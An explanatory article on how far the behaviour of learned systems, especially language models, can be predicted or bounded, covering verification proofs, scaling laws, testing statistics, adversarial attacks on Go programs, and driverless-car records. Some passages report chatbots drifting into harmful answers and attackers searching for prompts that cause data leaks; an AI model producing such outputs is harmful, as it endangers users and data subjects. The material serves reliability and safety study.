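# Predictability and Bounds on the Behaviour of Learned Systems in High-Stakes Settings

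## What does it mean to bound the behaviour of a learned system?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Learned systems recognise images, help to steer cars, read medical scans and, in the case of language models, write text and operate other software. Bounding the behaviour of a learned system means stating a limit on what it will do, or on how often it will do it, and giving grounds for believing that limit. An engineer can look for those grounds in the written rules of an ordinary program, but for a learned system they have to come from tests, statistics, mathematical proof or study of the fitted numbers.

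### Written rules and fitted numbers

A thermostat follows a simple written rule that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 24. Anyone who reads the rule knows what the thermostat will do at 23.9 degrees, at minus 40, and at temperatures nobody has tested.

Written rules can be much less trivial than this and still allow the same certainty. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, consider a train that must stop before a point *e* on the track. The train is at position *p* and moves at speed *v*. It can accelerate at rate *A* and brake at rate *B*, and its controller makes a fresh decision at least every *T* seconds. The controller may accelerate only if

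*e* − *p* > *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/2*B*

The first two terms on the right are the distance the train covers, while accelerating, before the controller next decides. The last term is the distance it then needs to stop from its higher speed. For a train at 20 metres per second, with *A* = 0.5, *B* = 1 and *T* = 1, the right-hand side is about 230 metres, so the train may accelerate with 231 metres left but must brake with 229. The proof covers journeys of any length, from any starting speed and position at which the train could still stop in time. It also assumes, among other things, that the brakes deliver *B*, so it doesn't apply if icy rails prevent them from doing so.

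Aircraft makers use this kind of reasoning on a large scale. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe Astrée, a tool that checks flight software of up to a few million lines for errors such as invalid arithmetic or access to the wrong part of memory. The tool is sound, which means that any property it reports as proved does hold. In exchange, it occasionally raises a false alarm. But the established tools were made for hand-written code, and in 2021 Urban and Miné still called research on equivalent methods for machine learning extremely limited.

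A small calculation shows why learned software is harder. The usual learned system is a neural network, which consists of many simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron with two inputs, weights 1 and −1, and bias 0:

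output = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

For inputs 3 and 2, the output is 1. For inputs 4 and 9, the sum is −5, so the output is 0. If both inputs lie between 0 and 10, the output must too, which is a very modest bound on a neuron's behaviour.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, combines this neuron with two others to get ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂) − ReLU(−*x*₂). The last two terms always add up to *x*₂, so one line of algebra proves that the network outputs the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then keeps the layout and changes the weights. The three neurons become ReLU(0.33*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂), ReLU(−0.1*x*₁ + 1.13*x*₂) and ReLU(1.03*x*₁ − 1.03*x*₂). The network multiplies their outputs by 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97 respectively, then adds the results together with 0.07. The function this second network computes is far from obvious. Inputs 3 and 2 give 3.049, inputs 4 and 9 give 9.026, and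 inputs 4 and 93 give 92.79, so anyone who saw only those results would guess that it also outputs approximately the larger number. For inputs −5 and −5, however, all three neurons output zero and the network returns 0.07.

Every weight in the second network is visible and the arithmetic is simple, but the weights do not amount to a rule that a person can read. Real networks have thousands to many billions of weights, and a training procedure sets them by small repeated adjustments, each meant to reduce the network's error on a collection of examples. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes the resulting behaviour as emerging from the interaction of millions of parameters rather than from explicit rules.

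### How a language model produces text

A language model is a large neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt make up the model's output distribution. Softmax never yields exactly zero, so every response that the vocabulary can express, including harmful ones, has at least a tiny probability unless the designers cut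 off unlikely tokens by some other means.

After this basic training, developers usually apply preference training, which adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce responses that people, or a model standing in for them, rate more highly. Many methods also keep the adjusted model close to the reference model, which is the model before this step.

### What the limit applies to

Any bound needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do that a machine can check. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop offered definitions of safety ranging from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen" (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). Only the first is precise enough for a computer to check.

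Learned systems are often most useful where specifications are hardest to write. Bollig gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of animals. If someone could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog, the network would probably be unnecessary. Engineers can still specify narrower properties, such as that a small change to the picture must not change the answer. Correctness is also hard to specify for text. Sifakis contrasts checking that a temperature is below 24 degrees, which requires comparing two numbers, with checking that "Paris" correctly answers a question about the capital of France, which requires interpreting the words and knowing something about the world. Whether an answer is fair or appropriate also depends on who is judging.

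### Four claims that people confuse

Suppose a charity uses an agent, a language model that can also read files and send messages, to handle its correspondence. The charity instructs the agent never to disclose a donor's details. Testers send it 10,000 prompts and check each response with an oracle, a fixed procedure that decides whether the response breaks this specification. The oracle finds no leak. People could make at least four different claims based on this result, and the claims are easy to confuse.

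The testers have established that none of the 10,000 responses they checked showed a failure. The same prompts might still produce a leak on a second try, because the model draws its tokens at random. The result also depends on the oracle. If the oracle searches only for names and addresses, it will pass a message about "the retired surgeon who paid for the village hall roof", even if that description identifies someone. Sifakis stresses that one counterexample refutes a property, while no finite run of successes proves it for every case. Testers also cannot safely concentrate on the hard cases and take the easy ones for granted, since a driving system that copes with a complex junction may still fail at a simpler one.

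The charity might instead claim that leaks are rare, for example that fewer than three prompts in 10,000 produce one. If 10,000 independent tests produce no leaks, they support that claim with about 95 per cent confidence. Such a claim is a probabilistic bound, a limit on how often something happens when inputs or outputs come from a stated distribution. It covers prompts that nobody tested, but it still allows failures. At a million prompts a month, a rate just under three in 10,000 would mean nearly 300 leaks. The bound also holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. If the testers wrote polite enquiries from supporters, it does not apply to prompts from a fraudster searching for wording that causes a leak.

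Researchers use the term distribution shift for such differences between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use. An adversary can cause it, but so can ordinary changes. The charity might open an office abroad and receive prompts in another language, or give the agent a new tool. Bollig's second network is a small example, since it looks reliable on a handful of positive numbers but goes badly wrong on negative ones. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* describes probabilistic methods as brittle for this reason and adds that they can miss rare events.

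A worst-case bound holds for every input in a stated set, whether common, rare or chosen by an attacker, so it doesn't depend on a distribution. For the charity's agent, the claim might be that no prompt of up to 20 tokens leads to a leak. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ such prompts, too many to test, so the claim would need a proof. Because softmax gives every response some probability, the charity would also have to specify either that the most probable response to each prompt contains no leak, or that the chance of a leak stays below some figure for every prompt.

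When the set of inputs is small enough, engineers can check every one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes this for aviation networks that replace large decision tables. Engineers compare the network with the tables at every point on a grid of inputs and store every deviation, so that no error remains on the grid. The guarantee covers readings between grid points only if the system first rounds them to the grid. A worst-case analysis can also show that a system is unsafe. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a written controller for a car on a single lane never causes a collision, however long the trip. They then checked two trained networks against the conditions from that proof, and found and exhaustively mapped unsafe behaviours in both. They traced part of the problem to the training simulator,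 which did not match the specification.

Training alone does not justify the last claim, that the agent cannot disclose a donor's details at all. Designers can sometimes get close to this guarantee by imposing a limit from outside. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes "shield layers", which assign zero probability to any output that would violate a given constraint, and mentions methods that force a language model to keep to a given grammar. A similar layer could prevent the agent from printing a donor's exact name, but it would not stop the sentence about the surgeon. Removing the agent's access to the donor file would be safer still, but the agent could then no longer write to donors.

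Even a proof as strong as the one for the train holds only if the brakes work as assumed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes this kind of dependence explicit by requiring a formal specification, a world model and a verifier for any quantitative guarantee. The world model describes the system's surroundings mathematically, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that description. When someone says that a real machine cannot fail, it is usually worth asking which inputs the claim covers and what it assumes.

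### When the stakes are high

How strong a claim about a system's behaviour needs to be depends on the harm a failure could cause. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* counts transport, health and social care as safety-critical domains because failures there can cause physical, psychological and social harm. The workshop participants observed that a robot spilling water is a trivial problem in a laboratory but does more harm in the home of someone who needs assistance. They also noted that one bad driver endangers the people nearby, while a fault in the decision-making software of a whole fleet puts every car in it at risk. This matters for learned systems because thousands of copies may run on identical weights.

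Aviation has put numbers on these judgements. In the United States, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the requirements for large aircraft, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the accompanying guidance. The more severe the effect of a failure, the rarer it must be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
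|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than three centuries to fly that many hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to apply the same figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

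The figure dates from work on Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a target of one in ten million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided by 100 to get one in a billion hours for each. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft built this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it warns against relying on the number alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable it is. The probabilities also apply only to hazards that are "statistically controllable". A network's mistakes may not qualify, because every copy makes the same mistake on the same input.

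Sifakis uses a slightly looser figure for critical systems, around one failure in 100 million hours, and concludes that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee that rate. If each of the charity's 10,000 test prompts counted as an hour of operation, the tests would cover a hundred-thousandth of a billion hours.

Can anyone bound the behaviour of a learned system tightly enough for high-stakes settings, and what would they have to give up to do it? Preference training for safety makes harmful responses less likely, but does it bound behaviour at all, or does it only improve test results?

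## Can behaviour be predicted from training and average performance?

Developers can forecast a language model's average error quite accurately before they train it, but a model with a good average can still behave very differently in a particular case. If developers could forecast individual responses equally well, high-stakes users would need far fewer tests and proofs.

### What scaling laws predict

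During basic training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. For each prediction, developers compute the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these values. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.69.

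Loss falls smoothly as developers add weights and training text, and an equation that describes the fall is called a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/*D*⁰·²⁸

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain at any scale, because text is partly unpredictable. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the equation gives 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about a hundred times as much computation and gives 1.81, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 14 to 16 per cent. Other researchers later revised the constants but kept the form of the equation.

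Developers can forecast some benchmark averages too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and also predicted its average success on groups of programming problems. Most of the programming forecasts were close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The report also notes that success on an individual problem sometimes falls as models grow.

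Rare behaviour hardly affects an average over so much text. Suppose two models are identical except on one token in a million, where the second model's loss is higher by 10, a huge amount. Its average loss would be only 0.00001 higher, far too small a difference for a scaling law to predict. Yet those tokens might be the ones in which the charity's agent discloses a donor's address.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

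A network's training data and test score do not determine how it will behave elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Many different sets of weights fit the data and score equally well, so which set the developer gets depends on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights.

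Two versions of an epidemic model can fit the same early case counts and still predict different peaks. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of *β* − 1/*d*, where *β* is the number of people each patient infects per day and *d* is the number of days a patient stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 if *β* is 0.3 and *d* is 10, and also if *β* is 0.45 and *d* is 4. Under the standard equations, however, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at once at the peak in the first version, compared with about 12 per cent in the second. More case counts from the same early weeks wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

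D'Amour and colleagues showed the same thing in older image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of one network on the same photographs and varied only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies all got about 76 per cent right, with a standard deviation of roughly a tenth of a percentage point. On pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was more than two points. A developer who chose a copy by its score on ordinary photographs would therefore have learned very little about how well it handled pixelated ones. This variation is also one reason to ask whether safe behaviour learned in training holds in new situations.

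### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measured how inconsistent current language models can be despite a high average score. The researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From the results, the researchers estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four variants in a group four times.

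The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. They averaged only 86 per cent when all 16 answers had to be right. Further down the ranking the difference was much larger:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
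| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of this follows from multiplying probabilities. If GPT-6.2 Astra failed independently on 2.2 per cent of tries, it would succeed on 16 in a row about 70 per cent of the time. It did better because its failures cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

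The exam doesn't measure failure rates in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development. It also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. Individual volunteers answered about 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' score on a single try, and nobody asked the volunteers to repeat the exercise. The right-hand column still matters to anyone who plans to run a model unattended thousands of times a day.

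An average also depends heavily on which tasks it includes. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), researchers gave 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, to six models current in mid-2026. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent despite its strong results in reasoning and coding.

### Superhuman programs that lose

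Good average performance does not guarantee a good worst case, even in the board game Go, where conditions seem favourable. The best Go programs play far better than any human, have only a limited set of legal moves each turn, and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, at a superhuman setting. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

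The attacker lost even to amateurs, but it had learned to steer KataGo into positions that the program evaluated very inaccurately. Human experts could copy the method and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the attackers "are still pretty weak" and said he had wrestled with whether "superhuman" was still the right word for the programs they beat.

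A weakness that people can understand and avoid sounds easy to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- **Practice on known weak points.** KataGo's developer added positions based on the attack to its training games, and the retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further, using 8 per cent of the computation spent on the defence, and its win rate rose from zero to 92 per cent.
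- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent of games at a superhuman setting, though it did less well when the defender searched further ahead.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers built a professional-level program on another architecture, in case KataGo's was to blame. It had the same weakness.

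*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that both kinds of extra training did stop the original attack and made new ones harder to find. More search also helped, but one attacker still won 56 per cent of games against a KataGo network from May 2024 running 65,536 search steps per move, about a thousand times the number at which KataGo becomes superhuman.

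Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that practises only against copies of itself rarely meets positions that those copies would avoid, so training does little to make it judge them correctly. If that is right, the weakness is a case of distribution shift in which the opponent deliberately seeks out positions that were rare in training.

The newest network they attacked was from May 2024. KataGo has improved since then, and its training site announced another large and very strong network in April 2026. We can't tell from greater strength in ordinary games whether the weakness has gone, because the earlier networks were also superhuman in those games.

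### Predicting the individual case

Average performance doesn't show which cases will fail, but a trained predictor might. Human intuition is a poor predictor. Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of question people got wrong most often tended to be the ones models got right. Questions that all four volunteers solved were no easier for models than questions that three of them solved.

A model's success on one question is also weak evidence that it will succeed on close variants. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. Other models' failures on exactly the same question are more informative. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three variants together accounted for 11. Other models'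 failures are useful for finding bad questions in a fixed test, but less useful for predicting how a model will respond to a prompt that no model has been given before.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried a more general approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rated questions on 18 scales according to what each one requires, such as specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning, then used a model's record on rated questions to predict whether it would answer a new one correctly. Microsoft Research, which took part, reports about 88 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o, a 2024 model. That is good enough to help decide which questions to send to which model, but roughly one prediction in eight is still wrong. High accuracy can also come from always predicting success, which would be right 80 per cent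 of the time for a model that succeeds on 80 per cent of questions.

A more ambitious proposal is to predict when a conversation will turn harmful. The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo published it in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026, and Live Science covered it that month in *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. Their method uses the vectors, long lists of numbers, that represent text inside a language model. The dot product of two vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, roughly measures how strongly one piece of text draws the model towards another. Here, *A* is the vector for the user's question, *B* is the average vector for a set of acceptable answers, and *U* is the average vector for a set of undesirable answers.

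If *A*·*U* is greater than *A*·*B*, the formula predicts an undesirable answer immediately. Otherwise the model starts acceptably, and its output is added to the context. If *B*·*U* is greater than *B*·*B*, each acceptable phrase moves the context closer to the undesirable answers, until the model produces one. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) gives an example with two-number vectors: *A* = (0.4, −0.3), *B* = (0.8, 0) and *U* = (0.9, 0.5). Here *A*·*B* is 0.32 and *A*·*U* is 0.21, so the answer starts acceptably. But *B*·*B* is 0.64 and *B*·*U* is 0.72, so it later becomes undesirable.

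The main test in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) was small: seven open models, with 124 million to 12 billion weights, were each asked three loaded questions, including "Are vaccines dangerous?" In 19 of the 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether the undesirable content would come immediately or later. Excluding two borderline cases made it 18 of 19. In an earlier test on six of these models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, whereas always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13. The method also has trouble with negation, because "The Earth is not flat" lies close to "The Earth is flat" in the model's internal representation.

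The physicists had no access to the internal vectors of large commercial chatbots, so they could only check whether published results fitted the general pattern. In 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had come to harm, a higher share of undesirable content earlier in a conversation strongly predicted more of it later, while the conversation's length made almost no difference. This result is consistent with the formula, but also with many other explanations.

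Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports that the team asked the same models the same questions in two different orders. One order produced an undesirable answer to every question, and the other produced an acceptable answer to every question. A test that puts each prompt to a model in a fresh conversation would not detect this effect, which matters even if the formula fails on larger models.

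### Where an average is enough

For many uses, none of this is a serious problem. Suppose the charity's agent sorts incoming letters by subject and gets 97 per cent right. Out of 10,000 letters, about 300 will go to the wrong desk. If the mistakes are independent, the number will nearly always fall between 250 and 350. Staff can redirect those letters, and the manager can plan for the extra work without knowing which letters will be missorted.

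Averages are even more useful when somebody can easily check the answers. A programmer with a good set of tests can throw away nine failed attempts and keep the tenth. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models could almost always solve at least one variant in a group on at least one try, so when answers can be checked, their inconsistency does little harm beyond the time spent on retries. KataGo's vulnerability to an attack also matters little to someone who only uses it to review their own games and won't play that attack.

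Better average performance usually brings better consistency. The models rank almost the same on a single try at the exam as on all 16 tries, so developers who raise the average are probably also making most individual failures rarer.

Distribution shift can still make the letter-sorting estimate wrong. For example, a new donation form that confuses the agent could cause it to misroute thousands of letters in a week. The total harm from errors also has to be something the charity can tolerate. Staff can redirect 300 letters, but they can't retrieve a donor's address once the agent has sent it to a stranger. To bound how often the agent discloses addresses, the charity has to measure that directly.

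## How much can failure-free testing show?

The most direct way to measure how often a system fails is to run it many times and count the failures. The best possible result is no failures, and a short calculation shows how much a tester can conclude from it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *e*⁻ᵖⁿ. Let α be the risk of being misled that the tester will accept. If *p* were ln(1/α)/*n* or higher, the chance of *n* passes would be α or less. After *n* passes, the tester can therefore state with confidence 1 − α that

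*p* < ln(1/α)/*n*

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/*n*. For the charity's agent, 10,000 clean tests therefore gave a limit of three leaks in 10,000 prompts. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent for the same limit takes only about 50 per cent more tests, since ln(100) is 4.6, but making the limit ten times smaller takes ten times as many. A single failure in the *n* tests raises the 95 per cent limit to about 4.7/*n*.

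Here is what the rule requires for the four aviation targets, at 95 per cent confidence:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | about 340,000 years | about 340 years |

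Running extra copies of a program saves testing time only if the copies are tested in different situations. A thousand copies that all process the same recorded flight amount to one test.

### Ways around the waiting time

For ordinary software, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish the failure rates that life-critical systems require. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) independently reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Most of the work in both papers examined whether better use of the evidence could reduce the testing time required.

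Developers normally repair each fault that testing reveals, and Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate the resulting improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the faults that cause failures most often first, so each later fault takes longer to find and its removal helps less. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

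A tester could also start from other grounds for confidence, such as a careful development process. Bayes' rule, which turns a belief held before some evidence into the belief to hold after it, shows how far this goes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a tester who starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure should expect another *t* clean hours with probability

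*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours of testing, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. Likewise, an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first. Prior belief in the system's reliability can make up for less testing, but a tester who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 more or less has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

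Redundancy could support a claim of very rare failure without requiring tests to measure such a low rate directly, but the calculation depends on the redundant parts failing independently. Aircraft makers install several of the same part in case one wears out, and software can be made redundant in a similar way. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version is wrong on one run in a million, and the majority decides. If the versions fail independently, at least two are wrong on the same run with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one run a second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours, and testing only has to establish each version's rate of one in a million. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put the possible failure rate at anything from zero to about one in a hundred hours.

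Separately written programs don't fail independently. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Some of this comes from programmers making similar mistakes. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that versions would fail together even without similar mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so the others are more likely to fail too. Testing can't rule out joint failures at the rates that matter. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of running them side by side would probably show no joint failure.

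Learned systems may well be worse in this respect, since developers often train them on similar data. Many of the models in *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, failed on the same question. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. Redundancy still helps, but engineers can't calculate how much by multiplying failure rates.

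Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely have to act but are quick to test. Their flight-control example handles ten inputs a second. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, it would need only about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. Many learned systems are closer to this case than to flight control. The charity could run three million prompts through its agent and, if none caused a leak, support a limit of one leak per million prompts. Supporting a much lower limit would mean extrapolating from outputs the testers can observe to ones they can't.

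In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument and found its basic message still valid. They accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. A thousand machines, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could simulate three billion hours in about four months. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the oracle are correct, since a mistake in either can affect every simulated hour.

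Littlewood and Strigini also complained that some readers credited them with a fixed limit on what can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although they had said only that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They also complained that others used the impossibility of demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion to defend certifying software without demonstrating that rate. If they were rewriting the paper, they would put more emphasis on stating how confident anyone can be in a claim. They were disappointed that engineers had collected so little evidence about which methods work, including how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

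### Driverless cars

Cars are an easier case than aircraft because people set a much lower standard for them. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the failure-free rule to cars. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

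Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. The project became the company Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
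| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo hasn't passed RAND's test, though its total mileage happens to be almost exactly RAND's figure. The test requires zero deaths, and Waymo doesn't report deaths as a separate category. The company acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. RAND's figure is also based on a national death rate for all roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in and around five cities.

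The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. The rates in the table imply about 180 injury crashes, compared with more than 1,000 for human drivers over the same distance. With 180 events, the formula that Kalra and Paddock use gives the rate to within about 15 per cent. The human rate includes an upward correction for injury crashes not reported to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

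An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also supports Waymo's safety record. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers in three cities. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that in Austin, the fourth city in the study, Waymo's rate was higher than the human one. An average over all four cities would have hidden this. Waymo's own longer record shows 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin, but the two results don't necessarily conflict because they cover different periods and types of crash.

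The record therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on the same surface streets. It doesn't establish how the cars perform in snow, which is rare in the cities where they have driven, or on freeways, which Waymo leaves out because its cars have driven too few miles on them.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes another car trying to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department called the incursions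 an "imminent hazard".

None of this contradicts the crash statistics, which exclude freeways and would not count a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything. Three cars made the same kind of mistake at the same kind of place, as one would expect from a fleet running shared software. Technopolis News also reports that the incursions continued despite corrective steps taken after similar incidents in May, which makes it harder to justify applying an old record to a repaired system.

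### When the system changes

Strictly speaking, a failure-free record is evidence only about the version that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how bad the new fault might be. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the system for a long time afterwards. Pan and colleagues apply this to AI. They treat every change to a model, its data or its tools as a repair, after which developers must retest whatever the change affects. In a learned system, it may be hard to tell what a change affects. An engineer who edits one part of a hand-written program can sometimes show that the rest is unaffected, but retraining can change every weight in a network.

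Waymo's comparison pools the miles from all its software releases because, the company says, dividing them up would leave too few for statistical comparison. If a release drove 10 million miles without a death before it was replaced, those miles alone would only put an upper bound on its death rate of about 27 times the human rate.

Evidence from an old release is still useful, since a new release usually resembles the last one. Conservative Bayesian arguments can use this evidence without assuming too much. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who states a level of confidence in a claim about a failure probability. Suppose the expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. The expert hasn't said how often the system fails if that claim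 is wrong, so the cautious assumption is that it would then always fail. The overall chance of failure is therefore about one in 100, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's 1 per cent doubt.

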